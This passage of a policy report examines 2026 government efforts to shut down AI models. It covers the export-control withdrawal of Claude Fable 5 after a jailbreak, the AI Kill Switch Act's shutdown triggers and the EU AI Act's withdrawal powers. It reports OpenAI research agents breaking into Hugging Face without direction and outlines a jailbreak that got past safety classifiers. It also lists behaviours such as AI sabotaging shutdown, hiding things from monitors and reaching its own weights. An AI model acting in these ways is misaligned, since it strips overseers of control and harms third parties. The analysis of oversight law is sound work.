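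California wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation. A court order to change how OpenAI works would probably matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. OpenAI says it already does much of this, but with an order in place, a judge could penalise it for stopping. The state filed the suit just over four months after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, and no court has yet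 ruled on the allegations.

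## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in less than five hours. Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, which had done nothing resembling a crime themselves. In the Hugging Face case a month later, no public authority ordered anyone to switch anything off.

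Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. A company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

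### Three days from launch to withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

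Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a company source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

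Informal pressure achieved nothing for most of a day. Once Anthropic received a binding order, it took about four and a half hours to carry it out. Without some legal power behind the request, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online that weekend.

### What the letter did and did not require

Under an export control, a company needs a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. US rules also count releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees, though not permanent residents. Violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check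 nationality in real time.

Anthropic could have kept serving its American users if it had been able to identify them, so the letter did not formally order a general shutdown. The company also didn't have to delete the weights, stop training new models or withdraw its other products, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. This made the order easy to reverse, which is a considerable advantage when the evidence is uncertain. Anyone could confirm that Fable 5 was offline by trying to use it, but an inspector would have needed Anthropic's internal records to confirm that no foreign employee was still using either model.

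The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike those letters, which concerned specific customers, this one covered every foreign national.

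### The jailbreak and the dispute over evidence

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, draws on statements by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, to summarise the government's case that Anthropic had refused to fix a grave weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government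 asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls over such access a couple of weeks before the letter. If so, Anthropic had already faced the threat of export controls, even if the reason for imposing them in June was new.

Anthropic first objected to the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws,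 and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

Anthropic also objected to the standard for recalling a model. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

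These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not dangerous in itself. They don't fully resolve the government's concern, because Anthropic described the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, and a small gap in those safeguards could be a sign of larger ones. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. However, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

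Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the government had evidence it hasn't shared.

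Either way, officials were not enforcing a red line, because nobody had set a limit in advance. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had given agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models needed special attention. Lutnick's letter came on the tenth day of that period, so Anthropic had no threshold to test Fable 5 against before launch.

### How access returned

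Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government knew who would be using it, which fits the argument that danger depends on deployment as well as ability. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

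By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. The government gained more from the promises than from the classifier, which probably improved security only slightly if weaker models could already do what it blocks.

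Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises the settlement for including no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it isn't neutral, but the omissions still matter.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

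Fable 5 was a hosted model, so users abroad received its answers but not its weights. On the government's theory, the letter is lawful only if giving them this access is an export. But in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

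Commerce could reply that access leaks technology because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. The mere possibility of extracting technology therefore hasn't counted as releasing it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. On one reading, an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology. But the letter named the two models, not particular answers, so Commerce would still have to explain why a total ban was necessary.

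One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter also applied to Canadians. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that these letters don't need the same interagency review as licences. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

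No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Future orders could also go unreviewed, since a government can lift a control before a judge rules on the merits.

### What a letter can and cannot stop

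The June order is good evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide within hours if the developer cooperates. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 that quickly even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered it through their cloud services. OpenAI took days to shut down its own research model in July, but it had to find every internal use of the model, while Anthropic only had to cut off its users.

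Conditions for enforcing the order were close to ideal. The operator had a known address and much to lose, since it was valued at $965 billion and planned to sell shares to the public. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be harder. Neither model resisted, and nobody had to search for copies. A developer in China with no business in the United States, or a thief who had the weights, could have ignored the letter. Tech Policy Press notes that export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models.

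People who want governments to be able to pause AI can still take some encouragement from June. The administration interrupted a flagship product of one of the world's most valuable private companies, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. But the order paused only the availability of Anthropic's models, and the company remained free to train Fable 5's successor throughout.

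### The Pentagon's designation and the case for due process

Critics saw the order as arbitrary, partly because Anthropic was already in court against the same administration. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts. When they couldn't agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no US business had received before. The designation stops the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work, but it doesn't take any model offline.

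Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In late September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, rejecting the company's free-speech and due-process claims. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. This creates an awkward incentive, because a developer's continuing control over its model made the June withdrawal possible but counted as a security risk in the Pentagon case.

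Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with no decision yet, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request.

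The June order seems more likely to have been a hasty security decision than a reprisal. The warning came from Anthropic's own investor, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. Hegseth did publicly celebrate the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rival models, but neither fact proves a reprisal. Outsiders have to guess at the motive because officials published neither a standard nor their evidence.

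That secrecy could also make future systems harder to stop. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington. If foreign customers respond by running open-weight models on their own machines, a letter to a US company will stop fewer of the systems that authorities may need to shut down.

Anthropic does not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A full hearing before a shutdown would be too slow in a real emergency, but it could be held afterwards. US federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally lapses after 14 days unless they extend it. Under a similar rule, Commerce could still have forced Fable 5 offline on the first evening, but would have had to justify the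 order to a judge by 26 June. In July, Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who had questioned Lutnick, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a dedicated shutdown power.

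## The AI Kill Switch Act: a proposed power to order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to switch off their models, and would let the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The United States has no law written for this purpose. In June, officials used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes this as improvising with "a blunt trade instrument".

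Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047. It would have barred developers from training a very large model until they had the ability to shut it down fully. This requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. An earlier version would also have required a senior technical officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. H.R. 9917 does not require annual certification, but it would let a federal department order a shutdown without first going to court.

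### Which companies and systems it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Because this threshold is set in dollars instead of FLOP, developers could do more training before reaching it as the price of renting chips falls. For example, a training run on ten thousand chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, the run costs $120 million and the bill applies, but at $4 it costs $96 million and the bill doesn't.

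The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The revenue test spares small firms, but as drafted, the case for an exemption is strongest for the newest models, because the money must come from "such technology". If that means the particular model, Fable 5 would have been exempt when it launched in June 2026, since it had earned nothing in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra would be exempt until at least January 2027. A court might read the phrase to include a company's whole range of models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that would run the scheme, could also settle the matter when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and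 every year after that.

### What the off switch must do

CISA would have to require each company to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or DHS considers risky, and shut the system down entirely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures: slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A company might then be able to disable the cyber functions of a model that criminals were using for cyberattacks, while hospitals kept using it to summarise records.

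The bill doesn't specify how fast the switch must work or require anyone to test it. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last version of its research model. A company could easily believe its switch works until it has to use it, so a compulsory, unannounced drill with a time limit would be the most useful addition to the bill.

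A clause on minor violations could weaken the duty further. A company does not violate the law if it corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this might excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency, provided it repaired the switch in that time, though Lieu and Moran presumably had small lapses in mind.

### Which incidents would justify an order

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

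- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights, all without permission.

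Only the second requires harm. The others are behavioural red lines, so DHS could act before anybody died. Most of the national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed would not allow action that early. However, the fourth is extremely broad. A shopping agent that ignores a customer's budget to get a better product is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the definition sets no minimum level of seriousness. DHS would presumably ignore such a case, since any order must be proportionate. But companies would have to report every covered incident, and CISA might receive so many trivial reports that it missed an important one.

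The list does not include having a dangerous ability, even though the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the problems behind both the June order and the July break-in. In June, Fable 5 had done nothing that obviously fit any of the four descriptions, and officials feared only what people might do with it. If the same thing happened after H.R. 9917 became law, the government would probably have to use export controls again.

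Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline would not have helped with the false tip in Philadelphia, where most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed. Fifteen days is a long time in an emergency, but DHS wouldn't have to wait for the report if a victim or another agency alerted it first.

### From the order to a verified stop

The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, which the company would then carry out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no shutdown button of its own and no direct access to a developer's servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had obeyed.

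DHS would have to verify that confirmation through an audit, an on-site inspection, data from the company's systems or some other forensic review. This is a clear improvement on the June order, because outsiders could only partly verify compliance with it. Inspectors might have found the version of the research model that OpenAI overlooked in July.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would remain in force. If DHS didn't respond within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. DHS would have to explain its decision to Congress. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, whereas a temporary restraining order normally expires after 14 days. A shutdown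 based on weak evidence could therefore last for months.

Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which is substantial but affordable. The bill therefore also lets DHS refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to order compliance.

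### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

The sponsors cite the break-in as a reason to pass the bill, but a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or prompting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the break-in might therefore not qualify for a shutdown order.

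DHS could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face's live systems were not part of anyone's test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on the tasks it had set them. A government lawyer shouldn't have to resolve that question during an attack. Congress could avoid it by ending the exemption as soon as a system acts on a machine outside the test.

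The other obstacle, which is harder to dismiss, is that the bill's duties cover technology that a company offers to others, and most of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model. DHS might have been able to order OpenAI to stop GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, but not the model behind most of the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both doubts. SB 1047 would have suited this case better because its shutdown duty began before training and didn't depend on a product launch.

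Even with broader wording, a shutdown order would have come late, because nobody knew who the agents belonged to until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. The bill's provision for an inspection afterwards and its duty to preserve evidence would have been more useful.

### Open weights and other people's machines

Lieu accepts that the bill as written doesn't cover open-weight models. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he calls them a "difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like after downloading it, and the company can no longer fix it. He has not ruled out including such models in the alert system later. When CISA updates the definitions, it could also consider how a company releases its weights. The bill might then cover a large company that both publishes a model's weights and sells access to the model,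 but an order would still stop only the copies the company runs itself.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that US law could do more. Most people get open-weight models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them at a large cloud company, and a ban could apply to both. Ordinary businesses would be unlikely to use a dangerous model that was only available underground. This is convincing for businesses, but a criminal who has already downloaded the weights doesn't need the platform or a US cloud provider. H.R. 9917 doesn't include such a ban.

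If a system runs on machines its developer does not control, whether an order can stop it depends on what those machines hold. If they hold only an agent that relies on a hosted model, an order to the host is enough, unless the agent can switch to another company's model. DHS would then need a second order. If a cloud company runs the model under an agreement with the developer, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft did with Fable 5, the bill might cover the cloud company itself, because it applies to whoever operates a system and earns enough from it.

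The bill provides no way to stop a system running on a stolen copy of its weights, because the thief is not a covered company and the developer has no access to the machines. DHS could investigate and demand documents, but the bill would not authorise it to seize the computers or delete the copy. One trigger for a shutdown order is a system's unauthorised access to its own weights. This trigger is sensible because an order issued at that moment might still prevent a copy from getting out, while a later order to the developer would achieve little.

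### Arguments against a mandated switch

Free-market critics doubt that the bill would work in an emergency and worry about how officials would use it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of "a sort of false baseline of safety". On this view, companies would do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. Any minimum standard can have this effect, but competition hasn't yet produced much evidence that the existing switches work. Companies are already building emergency brakes, according to Axios, yet OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework. The risk is real if CISA accepts a written description of a switch, but it would be much smaller if companies had to pass a timed drill.

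Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty response to a single incident. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft Lieu posted is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Thierer says the system was directed to do something and did it, but nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, which is the most worrying part of the incident. Still, the sponsors have used the break-in to promote a bill that may not cover it, so it is fair to judge the bill by that case.

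Attackers might try to use the switch. In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that it would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that regulators should concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience. The danger would be greatest if one mechanism controlled many companies' systems. A 2024 proposal for AI chips that a regulator could disable remotely warned that criminals might target the mechanism, according to Slashdot. H.R. 9917 leaves each switch with the company that runs the model, and these companies can already turn their products off. An intruder with enough access to misuse the switch could probably do serious damage without it. The bill should still require companies to protect the switch, for example by having two people approve a full shutdown, and to verify that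 an order really comes from DHS.

The same op-ed mocks the bill as science fiction by describing an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. But the scenario is also a good test of a kill switch. A switch that depends on an ordinary login would fail. One that cuts the power or network connection might work, but the bill doesn't require either kind.

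Sudden shutdowns could hurt people who depend on a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and it would be even more serious for a hospital or power company. The bill does not require DHS to try a milder step first or to weigh the harm that the shutdown itself would cause, although the sponsors point to the graduated response and Lieu writes that the government would shut down a model only if restricting it were not enough. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but an actual order has to be proportionate only to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu could fix this by adding a sentence to the bill.

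The possibility of abuse is harder to deal with. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. Shutting down one company's model is much less drastic, but the difference will shrink as more people rely on AI to find information and write. Lieu's best reply is the June order, which shows that the government can already force a model offline with no published standard and little explanation. A law with listed triggers, reports to Congress and a route to court would constrain officials more. It would also make shutdowns easier to order, so the protections need to be good, and the lack of an expiry date is the most serious weakness.

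Thierer adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put US developers at a disadvantage. Lieu answers that the bill doesn't slow companies' model development. That seems right, because the bill mostly requires large, profitable services to have an off switch. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring one, although those voters don't necessarily support letting DHS order its use.

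### Proposals that would act before an incident

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that members of Congress have proposed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of legislation with some of the same elements. Common Dreams summarises the outline in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

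| Proposal | Main power before harm | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders after certain forbidden behaviour, but not for a dangerous ability alone | No testing scheme |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a release; limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval a model needs for release | Independent organisations |
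| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| Amodei's plan | Block unsafe models; delay their use in building successors | Independent testers, some inside companies |

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. Testing before internal use matters because the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for customers. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have challenged the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, but could also have misread the warning, as OpenAI's own staff did. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

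CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other bill in their comparison deals directly with the self-improvement that the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out. CAISI would first need a reliable measure of capability growth, which is difficult to find when tests go out of date as quickly as those for Astra did.

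Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require advanced models to be approved before release. This would be especially valuable if it covered models with published weights, because after publication one company's cooperation is no longer enough to stop every copy. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave more to outside auditors. Trahan introduced the original version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the new one. The revised bill would let states keep stricter rules, whereas the original would have barred them from adding certain new duties.

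Amodei would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, which would give testers time to examine the new model. Enforcing this would require detailed access to company records, so Amodei wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access". Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

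Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would bind, and the company's earlier lobbying gives some reason for caution. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that a draft the company had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might even make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. The November outline is considerably stronger, but it is not yet a bill. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is inadequate and have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control, though they would still have to define how powerful that is.

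These proposals could complement the AI Kill Switch Act. Testing before release might catch a dangerous ability that H.R. 9917 ignores, and an off switch would help when a test had missed something. The bills partly overlap, because the SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. Congress would need to decide whether Commerce or DHS has final authority, or a company could receive conflicting instructions. Developers would need an off switch about 90 days after H.R. 9917 became law, when its first rules would take effect, but most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

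### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills is law. Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. According to PolicyRisk, at least ten members had joined Lieu and Moran as cosponsors by 5 October, but only one of them was a Republican. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

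Lieu will be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats elected him on 18 November to chair their caucus. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" and in September signed a largely voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. If he vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Even if everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

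## The EU AI Act: prohibitions and the power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has some of the powers that members of Congress are proposing. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and carries out most of this work. The Act bans ten practices outright and places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

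### Ten prohibited practices

Eight of the bans, all in Article 5, have applied since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's annotated copy of the current text, shows that they are closely tied to particular uses. Two cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or circumstances. Five others ban social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, building face databases by scraping photos from the internet, reading emotions at work or school, and inferring traits such as religion from biometric data. The last restricts live facial recognition by police in public places.

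Police may still use live facial recognition for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, if a judge or an independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results. A law on shutdown orders could easily adopt the same rule.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Unlike the older bans, they come close to limiting the system itself. A company breaks the law if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if its system foreseeably produces it without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards.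 This is much like the if-then commitments Karnofsky described, but it is legally binding, and an inspector can check compliance by testing the system.

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But none of the article's ten bans mentions cyberattacks, weapons, self-replication or systems that nobody can switch off. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have violated any of them.

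### What happens above 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act deals with those dangers through a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society that is specific to the most capable models. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

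Developers may legally cross the threshold, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer may then argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks to address. A developer that meets these requirements may train a model a hundred times larger.

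The closest thing to a limit on capability is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its systemic risk unacceptable. Each company still writes its own criteria, as OpenAI did for "Critical", but the AI Office can now demand to see the reasoning and test the model. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, and signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply.

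Some critics of the compute presumption want stricter rules, while others want regulators to stop relying on compute. Toh and Jain would restrict access to the most powerful models. They would use training compute only as a minimum test, because it is coarse and algorithms keep improving, and would give more weight to tests for dangerous abilities. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the threshold the same year, arguing that compute is the best available first filter, provided regulators don't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

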